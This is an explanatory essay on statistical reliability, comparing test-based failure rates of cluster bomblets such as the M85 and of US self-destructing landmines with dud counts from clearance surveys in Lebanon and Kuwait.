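Engineers also use extreme stress to find weak points in a design, which requires no acceleration factor. Sandia National Laboratories' *A Statistical Perspective on Highly Accelerated Testing* (2015) accepts that this can be useful, but examines the stronger claim that a product has shown a certain reliability because a few units survived one very high stress. That claim depends on knowing how the chance of failure changes with stress, which a test at a single stress level cannot show.

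### Faults in devices that are waiting

Suppose a waiting device develops hidden faults, such as a flat battery or a corroded contact, at a constant rate λ, and technicians inspect it at intervals of length τ, repairing whatever they find. Each tooth of the saw-tooth curve then rises almost in a straight line from zero to about λτ, so the average chance of a hidden fault is about λτ/2. Lundteigen and Rausand derive the same result in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* and show that it is also the average fraction of time the device is out of action.

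HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, applies this formula to a shutdown valve with invented figures. Dangerous faults occur at a rate of 0.016 a year and the plant tests the valve fully every four years, so the average chance of finding it failed is 0.016 × 4/2, or 3.2%. Adding a partial test every three months, which can detect faults that account for slightly more than half of that rate, lowers the average to 1.5%. Even hourly partial tests would not bring it below 1.4%, because only the full test every four years can detect the remaining faults.

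Inspections of real equipment are often partial in this way. In *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016) write that assuming inspections reveal every hidden fault is too optimistic for many applications, since a realistic test may be impractical or dangerous. The problem is worse for munitions, because fully testing whether one explodes destroys it.

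Suppose the imagined device also has a remote off-switch, with a 1 in 100,000 chance each day of developing a hidden fault. With a full inspection every year, about 0.18% of the switches would be faulty at any given time, on average. With no inspections, about 1.8% would be faulty after five years. If the buyer then sent the command to switch off, about 181 of the 10,000 devices would stay on, assuming all were still in place.

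The buyer sends the command at the end of the five years, so the relevant figure is the chance of a hidden fault at that point, not the lower five-year average of 0.9%. Likewise, if an army stores a shell for 20 years and then fires it, the relevant chance is the one reached by year 20. If the hazard rises with age, the average understates the final figure even more. With k = 2 and a small chance of failure, the average is only about a third of the final figure.

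### When failures share a cause

A common way to protect against hidden faults is to install several copies of a part. Lundteigen and Rausand analyse a system with three copies that works as long as any two do. Engineers often assume that a fraction β (beta) of each part's faults come from a shared cause that disables all the copies at once, and that the rest are independent. The average chance of finding the system failed is then about

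((1 − β)λτ)² + βλτ/2.

The first term is small because two parts have to fail separately. The second equals the contribution of a single part with only the shared faults, so adding more copies does not reduce it. In the example, each part develops one dangerous fault per million hours, technicians inspect once a year, and β is 10%. Shared faults account for about seven-eighths of the total, and the system is about 6.5 times as likely to be out of action as it would be if all faults were independent.

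Choosing β is difficult. Analysts usually look for parts with the same manufacturer, maintenance or environment, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission warns in a report that uncertainties in this kind of modelling can also lead them to overestimate the potential for shared failures.

Shared faults also make the number of failures in a fleet less predictable. If the 10,000 imagined devices fail independently, the expected total after five years is 181, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of about 13, so the buyer can plan on between about 155 and 207 failures. Suppose instead that the only cause of failure is an event that sets off every device at once and has a 1.81% chance of happening within the five years. The expected number of failures is still 181, but the actual number will be either zero or 10,000. There is a 98.2% chance of zero, but 10,000 failures at once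 would be far more than bomb disposal teams could handle.

Most real fleets would fall between these extremes. Correlation multiplies the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, by 1 + (N − 1)ρ, where N is the number of devices and ρ is the correlation between any two. The same factor reduces the effective sample size for bomblets fired from the same shell. With a ρ of only 0.01, the standard deviation rises from 13 to about 134. If devices fail independently, the fraction that fails becomes more predictable as the fleet grows, because individual bad luck averages out. With any positive correlation, the uncertainty in that fraction eventually levels off.

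A fleet with a good service record may still be at risk of failing all at once. Suppose 10% of the imagined device's hazard comes from an event that would set off the whole fleet. Such an event has only about a 0.2% chance of occurring in five years, so the buyer will most likely see about 163 separate failures and conclude that the devices are doing slightly better than expected. The 18 million device-days give a good estimate of the rate of separate failures, but for an event that affects every device, they provide only five years of observation of one fleet. By the 3/n rule, five years without such an event would show only that it happens less than 0.6 times a year, or less than about once every 20 months.

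### Limits on the rate and limits on harm

A rule that limits the failure rate does not limit the number of failures. Suppose a law allows the imagined device if its rate of wrongful activation is at most 1 in 100,000 per day. One army fields 1,000 devices for a month and can expect 0.3 wrongful activations. Another fields 100,000 for ten years and can expect nearly 3,600. Both comply with the law. To limit the expected harm, the law would also have to limit how many devices an army may field and for how long.

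The time limit matters even more if the hazard rises with age. Suppose the law allows 10,000 devices and aims for no more than 100 wrongful activations. Devices with a constant hazard could stay in the field for about 1,005 days, but devices whose hazard rises with age (k = 2) could stay for only about 174. Both kinds would meet the legal rate on average over their first month, so a regulator with only the month-long test results could not tell which limit to set. The cautious choice would be to allow little more time in the field than the test covered, and to extend the limit as data on older devices accumulated.

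Limiting the number of devices in use makes sense only for some kinds of device. If driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, putting more of them on the road would increase crashes by driverless cars but reduce crashes overall, because each one replaces a more dangerous car. The crash rate per mile is then the right comparison, at least for independent failures. A mine left in a field after a war does not replace anything more dangerous, so every extra mine and every extra year adds to the expected harm.

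Shared faults are a reason to limit how many devices are in service at once, even when the device is safer than what it replaces. Shortening the service time makes a shared fault less likely to strike during use, but one that does strike can disable or set off every device still in service.

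## Cluster munitions: test results compared with battlefield surveys

A bomblet that fails stays on the ground, where a clearance team can find it. If the team can also work out how many bomblets landed there, it can calculate a failure rate and compare it with the rate from tests. Colin King, Ove Dullum and Grethe Østern did this for the M85. King is a former British Army bomb disposal officer, Dullum was chief scientist at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, and Østern worked for Norwegian People's Aid, an aid organisation that clears mines and supports the ban on cluster munitions.

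### The 2006 trial in Norway

Many governments considered the M85 the most reliable bomblet available. British commanders in Iraq in 2003 assumed that 0.74% would fail. In 2004 Norway told an international meeting that it would accept a failure rate of no more than 1% from its own bomblets, in any climate or terrain. Some of its 53,000 cluster shells, which made up about 40% of its artillery ammunition, contained M85s. In later tests in Norway, 2.3% of British M85s and 2.04% of Norwegian ones failed, and the defence minister ordered a larger trial.

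In autumn 2006, gunners fired 192 shells at a fenced field of sand and gravel in the mountains at Hjerkinn. Acoustic and optical sensors recorded the time and position of every explosion, and the gunners stopped for a day when the wind became too loud for the microphones. Of the 9,408 bomblets, 104 (1.11%) failed to explode.

The failure rate was higher when the gunners used more propellant. At the lower charge, 58 of 6,272 bomblets failed (0.92%), and at the higher charge, 46 of 3,136 did (1.47%). If the army had tested only the lower charge, the M85 would have appeared to meet Norway's limit. Averaging different kinds of test can also make a weapon look more reliable. Britain's defence ministry combined its 2.3% result with a 0.74% result from acceptance tests, which check new ammunition before an army takes delivery, and reported an overall rate of 1.9%.

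### Counting duds in southern Lebanon

Israel did not say how many M85 bomblets it fired into Lebanon in 2006, so the researchers had to estimate the number from the remains of the shells that carried them. Each shell opens about 500 metres above the ground and pushes out 49 bomblets. Its base falls near or behind them, and the empty casing lands farther along the line of fire, usually leaving a distinct crater. The researchers could count these remains to work out how many shells had opened over a site, then multiply by 49 to estimate the number of bomblets.

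A specially trained team from Norwegian People's Aid searched the surface and the top 20 centimetres of soil, and recorded and photographed each dud. The researchers also counted duds that Lebanese soldiers had already destroyed, if they could confirm the positions. They gave a failure rate for a site only when they had good evidence of the number of shells.

Clearance organisations had reported M85s, or a nearly identical bomblet without a self-destruct mechanism, at 107 places. The researchers confirmed 19 of these as M85 sites, studied six in detail and reached firm figures for three:

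- On stony land near the village of Aytarun, they counted 19 duds from at most four shells, a rate of at least 9.6%. One of the duds had killed a goat. They thought that three shells were more likely than four, which would make the rate about 13%.
- Around a nearby house with olive groves, they counted 17 duds from three shells, or 11.5%. One dud may have come from another shell that hit the ground unopened. Without it, the rate is 10.9%.
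- In a steep valley at Bafliyah, one shell left six duds, or 12.2%.

Three more shells struck the Bafliyah site, but they either hit the ground before opening or opened too low. They left 43 duds out of 147 bomblets, or 29%. The researchers excluded such shells because they wanted to measure the reliability of the bomblet, not the shell. Excluding them makes the comparison with the trial fairer but understates the danger to people living nearby. With all four shells included, a quarter of the bomblets at Bafliyah failed.

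At the other three sites, the researchers could conclude only that the failure rate was well above 1%. One site, a plot 50 metres square, had about 20 visible duds. At a 1% failure rate, about 40 shells would have had to hit that plot, and the researchers found no sign of so many.

The evidence from Iraq has the opposite weakness, because Britain disclosed that it fired 102,802 M85s there in 2003 but nobody counted the duds systematically. A Norwegian bomb disposal expert who worked near Basra recalled two or three duds per shell, and sometimes four, which would mean a failure rate of 4% to 8%. His recollection is much weaker evidence than the Lebanese counts, but it also suggests a rate well above what British commanders had assumed.

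### Whether chance or the choice of sites explains the gap

The three Lebanese sites had 42 duds among at most 392 bomblets from normally opened shells, or at least 10.7%. At the trial's rate of 1.11%, there would have been about four. If the bomblets failed independently at that rate, the probability of 42 or more duds would be less than one in a trillion trillion.

Bomblets from the same shell do not fail independently, so the real uncertainty is larger than if they did. With a modest correlation of 0.05 between them, the 95% range for the failure rate is about 5% to 16% at the Lebanese sites and 0.7% to 1.5% in the trial. Sampling error could mean that the Lebanese rate is really five times the trial rate rather than ten, but it cannot explain the whole difference.

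Miscounting the shells would not explain the difference either. If the researchers had missed one shell at each site, the combined rate would still be 7.8%. To bring it down to 1%, they would have had to miss more than 70 shells.

The choice of sites is a more serious problem. King and colleagues acknowledge that people reported only places where they had found duds, so the survey would miss any place where every M85 exploded. At a failure rate of 1.11%, about 58% of shells would leave no duds, and the rest would leave an average of 1.3 each, a failure rate of 2.6%. Leaving out the shells without duds could more than double the apparent rate, but it would not raise it tenfold. The effect would be greater if the duds were concentrated in a few bad shells.

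The rate may have been lower in at least one other site, where Mines Advisory Group, a British clearance charity, estimated 1.5% to 3% after a brief visit. It recommended a full search because it expected to find more duds. King and colleagues do not claim to have measured a national average, which could well have been below 10% but is very unlikely to have been as low as 1%.

### How little the trial tested the backup

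Self-destruct mechanisms, which several governments argued made bomblets like the M85 acceptable, lowered the failure rate in the trial only from 1.38% to 1.11%. Only 35 of these backups had to act, and nine of them failed. The other 26 reduced the number of duds from 130 to 104.

Nine failures in 35 attempts are consistent with a true failure rate between about 12% and 43%. Firing more shells at the same gravel would narrow that range slowly. A tester could learn more by firing into mud or snow, or by disabling the main fuze in some of the bomblets.

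In Lebanon, about half of the M85 duds from normally opened shells were fully armed, meaning both the main fuze and the backup had failed. In the trial, only nine of the 104 duds were armed. The dud rate rose most for armed duds, which the backup was supposed to prevent. They made up about 0.1% of all bomblets fired in the trial and about 5% in Lebanon, while unarmed duds rose from 1% to about 5%.

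If the backup worked as well in Lebanon as in the Norwegian trial, the main fuze must have failed in roughly a fifth of the bomblets, which would be surprising on hard ground. Otherwise, the backup must have performed much worse in Lebanon. Bad detonators could cause this, since the main fuze and the backup share a detonator. Researchers found some duds in which the self-destruct delay had burned without setting off the bomblet.

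### What might have caused the gap

Spin is the best-documented cause. The M85 needs the shell's spin to arm, but too much spin damages it. Inside the shell, the fuze of each bomblet sits in the hollow base of the next. As the bomblets fly outwards, the edge of one can scrape across its neighbour's fuze and crimp the slot that the arming slide moves through. The slide weighs only 4.5 grams, which is too light to push through the crimped slot. Fast spin can also bend the tab that holds a locking pin in place.

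In the trial, bomblets failed more often when the shell was spinning faster than about 160 turns per second as it released them. King and colleagues do not know which charge Israel used, but gunners usually fire this long-range shell with a high one, which would give about 185 to 195 turns per second. Guns with longer barrels can use even higher charges, which spin the shell at more than 200 turns per second. Spin probably explains part of the gap. But only 1.47% of the bomblets failed at the trial's higher charge, and a normal high charge fires the shell only about 6% faster than that.

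Bomblets can also damage one another after leaving the shell. During the trial, one or two from each shell typically exploded in the air, and in one case ten did. Their fragments hit other bomblets that had not yet armed. Collisions between bomblets can also tangle or tear off the ribbon that steadies each one and unscrews its firing pin. This damage also occurred in Norway, so it would explain the gap only if it was much more common in Lebanon.

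Soft ground and vegetation probably explain little of this gap, because the three sites were mostly hard and stony, though trees may have contributed. In 1999 the Norwegian army planted spruces on its range, found no bomblets caught in them and concluded that vegetation made no difference. But in Lebanon many bomblets caught in olive trees, which have very different foliage. King and colleagues consider the Lebanese conditions favourable overall.

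The Israeli bomblets dated from 1990 and were about 16 years old when Israel fired them, while those in the trial were eight or nine. Age may have mattered more than King and colleagues think. They discount it because the gap was small and the stock well maintained, but they also say that the self-destruct delay ages faster than other parts, and the large share of armed duds suggests that explosive components were failing. If age was the cause, the trial was an accurate test of nine-year-old bomblets but a poor guide to those nearly twice as old. The two armies' bomblets also came from different production runs, which may have differed in quality.

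Human error is another possibility, although the Israeli crews were professionals firing from their own territory with no one shelling them, and the survey had already excluded the most obvious errors. Crews set a timer that determines when the shell opens, and on steep ground a small mistake in range can make it open too low. If it opens below about 200 metres, the bomblets hit the ground faster and at a worse angle. If it opens above about 700 metres, the self-destruct mechanism may fire before they land.

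The evidence that the M85 failed more often in Lebanon than in tests is much stronger than any explanation of why it did. None of these causes clearly accounts for a tenfold difference, and the survey could not measure how much each contributed.

### "Hazardous" duds and the cement mixer

The M85's manufacturer, Israel Military Industries, claimed a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06%, which counts only fully armed duds. In the Norwegian trial, nine of the 9,408 bomblets were armed duds, a rate of nearly 0.1%. The expected number at the manufacturer's rate is five or six, so the difference could be due to chance, and the manufacturer may well have reported its own tests accurately. But in a 2007 letter to an Australian Senate committee, it compared its 0.06% with failure rates of 20% to 40% for American bomblets, which appear to include all duds.

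Norwegian People's Aid's slide presentation *PS* illustrates how much the definition of failure matters. If 350 of 5,000 bomblets fail but only 35 of those are armed, the failure rate is 7% and the "dangerous dud rate" is 0.7%. Before the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, Germany proposed prohibiting those with a dangerous dud rate of 1% or more, so a bomblet that failed 7% of the time could have been allowed.

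The narrower definition makes sense only if unarmed duds are safe. The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment expected to show that they were when it tested 133 unarmed duds from the 2006 trials of the M85 and a German bomblet, the DM1383. Researchers put the duds one at a time in cement mixers for up to 30 minutes to imitate rough handling and transport. Eighteen of the 93 M85s and 14 of the 40 DM1383s exploded. In separate tests on M85s without explosives, a single light hammer blow sometimes armed them.

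Half an hour in a cement mixer is a severe test. When the researchers dropped unarmed duds 12 metres onto a steel floor, only 2.4% of the M85s and 6.3% of the German bomblets exploded. An unarmed dud is probably less dangerous than an armed one, but it is not safe. Nine of the M85 duds in the trial were already armed and another 18 exploded in the mixers, so 27 were demonstrably dangerous, three times as many as the "hazardous" definition would count.

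The self-destruct mechanism can also make clearance harder. On some older bomblets, a disposal expert can push the arming slide back by hand to make the fuze safe, but the M85's slide locks in place.

### American bomblets and the 1991 Gulf War

The US Army's M42 and M46 artillery bomblets and M77 rocket bomblets have no self-destruct mechanism. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1993), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed their acceptance tests. The artillery bomblets failed about 2% to 3% of the time, but the Army tested them only at mild temperatures. The M77's failure rate varied from 2% to 23% between production lots. A full launcher load of 12 rockets carried 7,728 bomblets, so it could leave from 154 to 1,777 duds.

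The lots with a 23% failure rate had been chilled to -25°F (about -32°C) before testing, so their results are a poor guide to performance in a desert war. The Army had not retested them at desert temperatures. But before the war, more than half of its rocket lots had failure rates above its 5% goal, and it sent rockets from many of those lots to the Gulf.

Engineers who examined duds from the tests found a design fault. The M77's arming screw loosened when it turned clockwise, but the rocket spun the bomblet the other way, which could tighten the screw. A ribbon therefore had to shake the screw loose in the first second or so, while the bomblet was still tumbling. About half of the duds they examined had failed because the screw was not loose enough.

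Tests had revealed the high failure rate years before the Gulf War, but the Army did not investigate it until December 1989. The Army tolerated the failures because it had designed the rocket to stop a Soviet advance in Europe and did not expect its own soldiers to enter the areas they had fired on. In the Gulf they did, and bomblets killed at least 25 American military personnel. The Army later reversed the direction of the screw, but production was almost over, so fewer than 1% of the rockets would have the improved version.

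Commanders in the Gulf had expected 2% to 4% of bomblets to fail. According to GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), an Army study later estimated 8% overall. A bomb disposal commander estimated at least 15% to 20% for some Army bomblets in one division's area, and specialists estimated 40% for Air Force bomblets in another area with soft sand. Unlike the Lebanon figures, which came from counts, these are estimates by experienced people. The Army kept no record of how many bomblets failed in combat, so nobody can calculate a reliable rate for the war.

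After the war, a contractor clearing one of seven sectors of Kuwait reported about 118,000 bomblet duds, about 96,000 of them from a bomb called the Rockeye. The Pentagon later reported a 2% failure rate for the Rockeye. At that rate, about 4.8 million Rockeye bomblets would have landed in this one sector, nearly a quarter of the 20 million bomblets of all types that King and colleagues give for the entire war. The Pentagon objected that the contractor might have misidentified some of the munitions, but GAO replied that the Pentagon had offered no alternative data.

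In 2004 the Pentagon told Congress that most of its bomblets had failure rates of 2% to 6%, based on acceptance tests and checks of stored ammunition. Human Rights Watch's *The Current U.S. Cluster Munition Stockpile* compared these rates with other figures, including some from the Pentagon.

| Bomblets | Pentagon figure, 2004 | Other figure |
|---|---|---|
| In 155 mm artillery shells | 3% | 14% (Army study, 2000) |
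| M77, in rockets | 5% | 16–23% (earlier Pentagon report) |
| BLU-97, in air-dropped bombs | 4–6% | 7% (UN clearance in Kosovo) |

The gap for the BLU-97 is small, so tests do not always understate failures by a large factor. In the other two cases, both figures come from the US government and differ by a factor of three to five, so the failure rate someone quotes depends heavily on which document they use.

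### The 1% policy and the shells for Ukraine

In 2008 the Pentagon adopted a policy to ban its forces from using cluster munitions with a failure rate above 1%. The ban was due to take full effect in 2019, but the first Trump administration postponed it indefinitely in 2017 (Human Rights Watch, *US Central Command Contradicts Cluster Munition Policy*, 2026). Congress separately restricted transfers of such weapons to other countries.

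When the Biden administration was considering sending cluster shells to Ukraine in 2023, the Pentagon said it would choose newer variants with failure rates below 2.35%. The transfer needed a waiver because this was still above 1%, according to Defense Daily's *Cluster Munitions Under Consideration For Ukraine Have Dud Rate Below 2.35%*. The White House defended the decision, although more than two-thirds of NATO members had banned the weapon (Miller, Copp and Baldor, 2023, *White House defends giving cluster bombs to Ukraine*).

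The Army's study from 2000 put the failure rate of M42 and M46 bomblets above 14%. One common type of shell holds 88 of them, so it would leave about two duds at a 2.35% failure rate and about 12 at 14%. The two rates are not exactly comparable, because the 14% covers a whole family of bomblets, while the Pentagon said it was selecting the better variants. Selection could lower the rate considerably, since production lots differ so much. But the 2.35% would reliably predict the failure rate in Ukraine only if the tests behind it had included similar conditions, such as mud, snow and woodland.

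### The case for the official figures

Manufacturers and governments have reasonable arguments for relying on trials. In a trial, observers know exactly how many bomblets were fired and can count nearly every explosion, while surveyors have to reconstruct both numbers months later. Trials also allow a buyer to compare two designs under the same conditions. The M85 performed better than the older American types in Lebanon, where the UN-backed clearance centre estimated that about 25% of all bomblets had failed. King and colleagues accept that the M85 did better, but they cannot tell whether this was because of its self-destruct mechanism or better manufacturing.

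Armies also argue that cluster munitions are worth using despite their duds. An Army official told GAO that the weapons had destroyed targets quickly in 1991 and so reduced combat deaths, though he acknowledged that unexploded bomblets had put friendly troops at greater risk. This benefit may justify using the weapons, but it doesn't change how often bomblets fail.

Norwegian People's Aid had an interest in finding a high failure rate, and Norway's foreign ministry, which paid for the study, was then promoting a treaty against cluster munitions. But Norway also owned a large stock of M85s, and its defence scientists had expected the cement-mixer test to show that unarmed duds were safe. The survey's estimate was also conservative, because it assumed four shells at Aytarun when three were more likely and left out the shells with the most duds. These choices make deliberate exaggeration unlikely,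 though a survey by a team with no position on the treaty would be more persuasive.

King and colleagues argue that no treaty based on a maximum failure rate could work, mainly because testing on realistic ground would require a slow and dangerous search for duds in mud or undergrowth. This conclusion goes beyond their counts, and the Lebanese survey does not prove that such testing is impossible.

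### Use, production and claims up to 2026

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans the use, production, transfer and stockpiling of these weapons. It has 112 member states, and another 12 have signed but not ratified it. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first member to leave. Human Rights Watch (2026), which contributed to the *Cluster Munition Monitor 2026*, the annual report of the campaign against these weapons, lists five users between mid-2025 and mid-2026, all outside the treaty: Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine. The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) reports that there were also allegations against Israel and the United States, which the Monitor could not verify.

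Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, the third-highest annual total since the Monitor's records began in 2010. Most of the casualties were in Ukraine, and 87% were civilians, according to The Straits Times' *Cluster bomb casualties near record, driven by war in Ukraine*. The total includes both people hit during attacks and people hurt later by duds, so it cannot be used to estimate a failure rate. Russia maintains that the weapons are lawful and that humanitarian problems come from improper use.

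The Monitor found evidence of production in nine countries, including Russia, China, South Korea, Poland and Israel. Israel had announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making cluster munitions. Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026 Major Findings* (2026) reports that in September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to produce them for the United States. Press reports put the contract's value at no less than $210 million. In August 2026 the US State Department told Congress of a planned delivery of nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions. By then the United States had made at least seven shipments to Ukraine, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Monitor*.

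Claims of very low failure rates have returned as production has resumed. Human Rights Watch notes that the United States still buys and sells types that it says fail less than 1% of the time. When Lithuania announced its withdrawal in 2024, it argued that better safety and self-destruct mechanisms now minimise the humanitarian problem. Norwegian People's Aid responded in September 2025 by reissuing the study by King and colleagues with a new preface. According to the new preface, Russia and others have developed new self-destruct mechanisms since 2008, but no manufacturer can achieve a 1% failure rate in combat.

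That claim is stronger than a survey of one bomblet made in 1990 can support. A newer design might do better than the M85, for example if its backup used a separate detonator and could work even when the main fuze had not armed. But the M85 also came with test results showing a dud rate of around 1%, and its buyers learned how it performed in war only after people counted the duds.

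## Self-destructing mines: the claimed failure rate and what clearance teams found

The M85's backup has to work 15 seconds after the bomblet arms, while the self-destruct mechanism in many American landmines may have to work after 15 days in the open. The Pentagon claimed this mechanism fails only once in 10,000 times, which implied about 12 duds from all the mines US forces used in the 1991 Gulf War. A contractor clearing part of Kuwait after the war reported nearly 2,000 duds.

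These are scatterable mines, which aircraft, artillery or vehicles spread in large numbers on the surface. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Landmines*, they allow a commander to lay a minefield during an attack. Aircraft drop Gator mines in bombs that each hold a mixture of antitank and antipersonnel mines. Artillery fires the RAAM, an antitank mine, and the ADAM, an antipersonnel mine. The Volcano system launches mines from a vehicle.

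### From launch to dead battery

A 1998 Army field manual, which GAO quotes in its 2002 report on landmines in the Gulf War, describes how a scatterable mine works. Before it can arm, the mine needs both a physical signal, such as the spin of a shell, and an electronic signal at launch. The electronic signal also starts the self-destruct timer, which usually runs for 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. After a short countdown that gives the mine time to come to rest, a self-test checks its circuits. About 0.5% of mines fail this test and blow up at once, and the rest become active.

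If no target comes, the mine should blow itself up when 80% to 100% of the set time has passed. A four-hour mine may therefore explode at any time after 3 hours and 12 minutes, and a 15-day mine at any time from day 12. If the self-destruct mechanism fails, the mine should self-deactivate when its battery runs out, within 120 days.

The Pentagon put the reliability of self-destruction at 99.99% and that of self-deactivation at more than 99.999%. If the two failed independently, both would fail in only about one mine in a billion. The office in charge of the mines said that none of them stayed hazardous on the battlefield. It based this on 14 years of proving-ground tests, in which none of almost 67,000 mines was left live.

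By the 3/n rule, 67,000 independent trials without a failure support the claim that fewer than one mine in about 22,000 stays live. That is enough for the 99.99% figure but not for 99.999%, which would take about 300,000 trials without a failure. No practical number of trials could demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion.

The test result is also a little better than the claimed rate would predict. If self-destruction really failed once in 10,000 times, about seven of the 67,000 mines should have failed to explode, and the chance of none failing was about 0.1%. The Pentagon may have rounded the mines' reliability down to be cautious. Or the testers may not have counted a mine as "live" if it had never armed or its battery had died, in which case the test is weak evidence of how many unexploded mines were left on the range.

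International law sets much looser limits. Amended Protocol II, a 1996 agreement on mines and booby traps under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, sets two limits for remotely delivered antipersonnel mines in its technical annex. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still function as a mine after 120 days. A design that only just met the first limit would need a backup that failed no more than once in 100 times to meet the second. Mines that never activate do not count towards either limit. The protocol sets no numerical limits for remotely delivered antivehicle mines, and it requires them to have a self-destruct or similar mechanism, with a backup, only as far as is feasible.

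### Twelve expected duds and 1,977 reported

The US armed services reported using 117,634 mines in the Gulf War, all of them self-destructing. At the claimed rate of one failure in 10,000, about 12 should have failed. Conventional Munitions Systems (CMS), the contractor that also reported the 118,000 bomblet duds, listed 1,977 mine duds in its sector, which was one of seven in Kuwait.

| Mine | Reported used in the whole war | Duds reported in one sector |
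|---|---|---|
| Gator, antitank | 89,235 | 205 |
| Gator, antipersonnel | 27,535 | 841 |
| RAAM, antitank | 432 | 746 |
| ADAM, antipersonnel | 432 | 185 |
| Total | 117,634 | 1,977 |

CMS had more than 500 employees in Kuwait, about 150 of them retired US military disposal experts. Kuwait paid CMS for the area it cleared, not for each item it found, so CMS had no obvious reason to inflate the count. The Pentagon's project manager for mines visited the operation in 1992 and judged its techniques, training and records to be thorough and accurate.

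Even so, some of the figures are wrong. CMS reported 746 RAAM duds, but the Marines, the only service that reported using RAAMs, fired 432. CMS also called them "M75" mines, the Army's name for a different antitank mine that US forces took to the Gulf but reported not using. The 185 reported ADAM duds look doubtful too, since 185 duds from 432 mines would be a failure rate of 43%. RAAMs and ADAMs made up less than 1% of the mines used but 47% of the reported duds. The CMS report includes photographs of both types, so at least some of these duds were real, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from the totals.

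The records of use are also uncertain. The Army was not sure whether it had laid two minefields of an unknown type. According to an Army report written after the war, the Air Force flew more than 35 Gator missions without reporting or recording them. If US forces used more mines than the records show, the true failure rate was lower than these numbers indicate. GAO interviewed seven former CMS employees, who stood by the figures, but it did not examine the evidence behind the figures.

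A fairer comparison leaves out the RAAMs and ADAMs. US aircraft dropped 116,770 Gator mines, and CMS reported 1,046 Gator duds. That is a dud rate of about 0.9%, still about 90 times the rate the Pentagon claimed.

Missing records could not explain this gap. At one failure in 10,000, producing 1,046 duds would take more than ten million Gator mines, and the United States owned only about 694,000 in 1990. If its forces had dropped every Gator mine known to be in the region, about 310,000, the failure rate would still have been about 34 in 10,000. Misidentification is also an unlikely explanation, because about 99% of the reported Gator duds would have had to be something else.

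The 0.9% figure is more likely too low than too high because it compares the duds in one sector with the mines used in the whole war. US aircraft dropped many Gators around suspected missile sites in Iraq, and GAO had no figures for duds there or in Kuwait's other six sectors. Marines also found that blowing sand had buried mines that were lying on the surface, so clearance teams may have missed some.

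CMS found about 3% of the antipersonnel Gator mines used in the war but only 0.2% of the antitank Gators. The antipersonnel mines may have failed much more often, or the disposal teams may have confused the two kinds. Such a mix-up would change the count for each kind but not the total number of mines found.

### Other tests of the same mines

The field manual that describes the self-destruct sequence states that no mines should remain after the set time, but then gives a rate of 2% to 5% for US scatterable mines that fail to self-destruct as intended. At that rate, the Gators alone would have left about 2,300 to 5,800 duds. The CMS count would not have surprised anyone who had relied on the Army's manual instead of the Pentagon's briefings.

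Tests after the war also produced failure rates far above 0.01%. An Army study in July 2000 reported dud rates of over 7% for RAAMs with short timers and over 10% for those with long ones. In a test of the Volcano system, 66 of 564 mines failed. Of these, 24 had never armed, one was a hazardous dud that could still explode, six exploded early and one exploded late. GAO does not describe the other 34.

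| Evidence | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon claim | Failures to self-destruct | 0.01% |
| Volcano test | Hazardous duds | 0.2% |
| Gators in Kuwait | Duds in one sector, as a share of all Gators used | 0.9% |
| Army manual | Mines that fail to self-destruct as intended | 2–5% |
| Volcano test | Hazardous duds and mines that never armed | 4.4% |
| Army study, 2000 | RAAM duds | over 7% and over 10% |
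| Volcano test | Failures of every kind | 11.7% |

The Volcano test alone gives rates from 0.2% to 11.7%, depending on what counts as a failure. One hazardous dud is too few to settle whether the Pentagon's figure was right for hazardous duds. If hazardous duds occurred once in 10,000 mines, a test of 564 would still have about a 5% chance of producing at least one.

The Army also suspended one production lot of ADAMs after it failed a test. It suspended use of the SLAM, a small hand-placed munition, because it did not self-destruct at the selected time. Soldiers were warned never to approach a SLAM after arming it. In all, GAO received records of reliability problems with eight self-destructing systems. The Pentagon said that every US mine since 1970 had used the same self-destruct and self-deactivation design, so a fault in that design could affect them all.

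The highest figure comes from Human Rights Watch, which cites a trade newspaper's account of court documents as saying that 40% of the antipersonnel mines for a system called MOPMS were hazardous duds. The documents came from a dispute over a troubled manufacturing contract, so the figure may reflect that factory's output more than the design.

### What the two reliabilities may have measured

The Pentagon's figures and the Kuwaiti count can both be roughly right if they measure different things. The Pentagon may have counted only armed mines that failed to self-destruct, while CMS counted any unexploded mine. A mine that never receives its electronic signal never starts its timer, so it becomes a dud before its self-destruct mechanism can work.

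In tests of the Gator, about 99% of the mines survived hitting the ground, and of those, 97% of the antitank mines and 95% of the antipersonnel mines armed. If the same rates held in the Gulf, about 4,000 Gators would have landed intact without arming. Some of these may have failed the self-test and blown up, but about 3,400 would still have remained. Even if every armed mine destroyed itself on time, that is more than three times as many as CMS found in its sector.

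Whole bombs can also fail, and seven dispensers malfunctioned in 58 Gator tests. An Air Force dispenser holds 94 mines, so a dozen failed dispensers could account for the number of duds, 1,046, but not for the mix CMS reported. Each would have left about three antitank mines for every antipersonnel one, and CMS reported four times as many antipersonnel mines as antitank mines. Arming failures at the tested rates would also have produced more antitank duds. So neither explanation fits unless CMS confused the two kinds or something else made the antipersonnel mines fail.

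GAO calculated that 12 duds should have remained by treating 0.01% as the rate for all duds. That is a fair reading of what the Pentagon told it, but the tests may have measured something else. The count from Kuwait is strong evidence against any claim that almost no mines remain unexploded, but much weaker evidence about how often an armed mine fails to self-destruct, because CMS did not report how many of its duds had armed.

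Multiplying the two reliabilities also requires the backups to be independent. The design is good in one respect, because the battery runs out whether or not the timer works, and if it runs out early, the mine can no longer attack or self-destruct. The M85's shared detonator lacks this advantage, since its failure can leave an armed bomblet behind.

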